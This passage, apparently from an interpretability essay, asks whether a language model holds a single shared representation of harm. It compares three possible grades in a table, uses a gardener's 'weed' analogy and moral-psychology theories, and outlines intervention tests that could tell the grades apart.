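The question of whether a model has "a concept of harm" combines at least three possibilities:

| Grade | What the harms have in common | What happens if researchers remove the common part |
|---|---|---|
| A common label | The model calls all of them harmful, but recognises each in its own way | There is no common part to remove before the answer |
| A common component with category-specific parts | Some of the model's activity is the same for every harm, and the rest depends on the kind of harm | The model gets worse at judging every harm, but can still use the specific parts |
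| A single representation used for every harm | Every judgement of harmfulness depends on the same internal state | The model can still tell malware from racism, but can't judge that either is harmful |

Gardeners consistently apply the label "weed" to plants that have no botanical property in common, only that somebody wants to get rid of them. A model could learn the word "harmful" in the same way, from many separate examples of what people call harmful.

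If all harms shared a component, they would resemble what Parkinson and colleagues call a family of judgements, except that every member would have at least one feature in common. Researchers would still need to work out what the component represents. Gray and Schein would expect it to represent an agent hurting a victim, while a defender of moral foundations theory might expect something more general, such as attention to what people intend.

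A model could have a single representation of harm even if different harms look different inside it. It could have separate directions for care and sanctity, for example, as long as it uses the same state to judge whether violations of either are harmful. Showing this would require interventions. Changing the shared state should change the model's judgement of a virus, a racist post and a tax fraud alike. If that state is held fixed, changing the category-specific activity should not affect whether the model judges them harmful.
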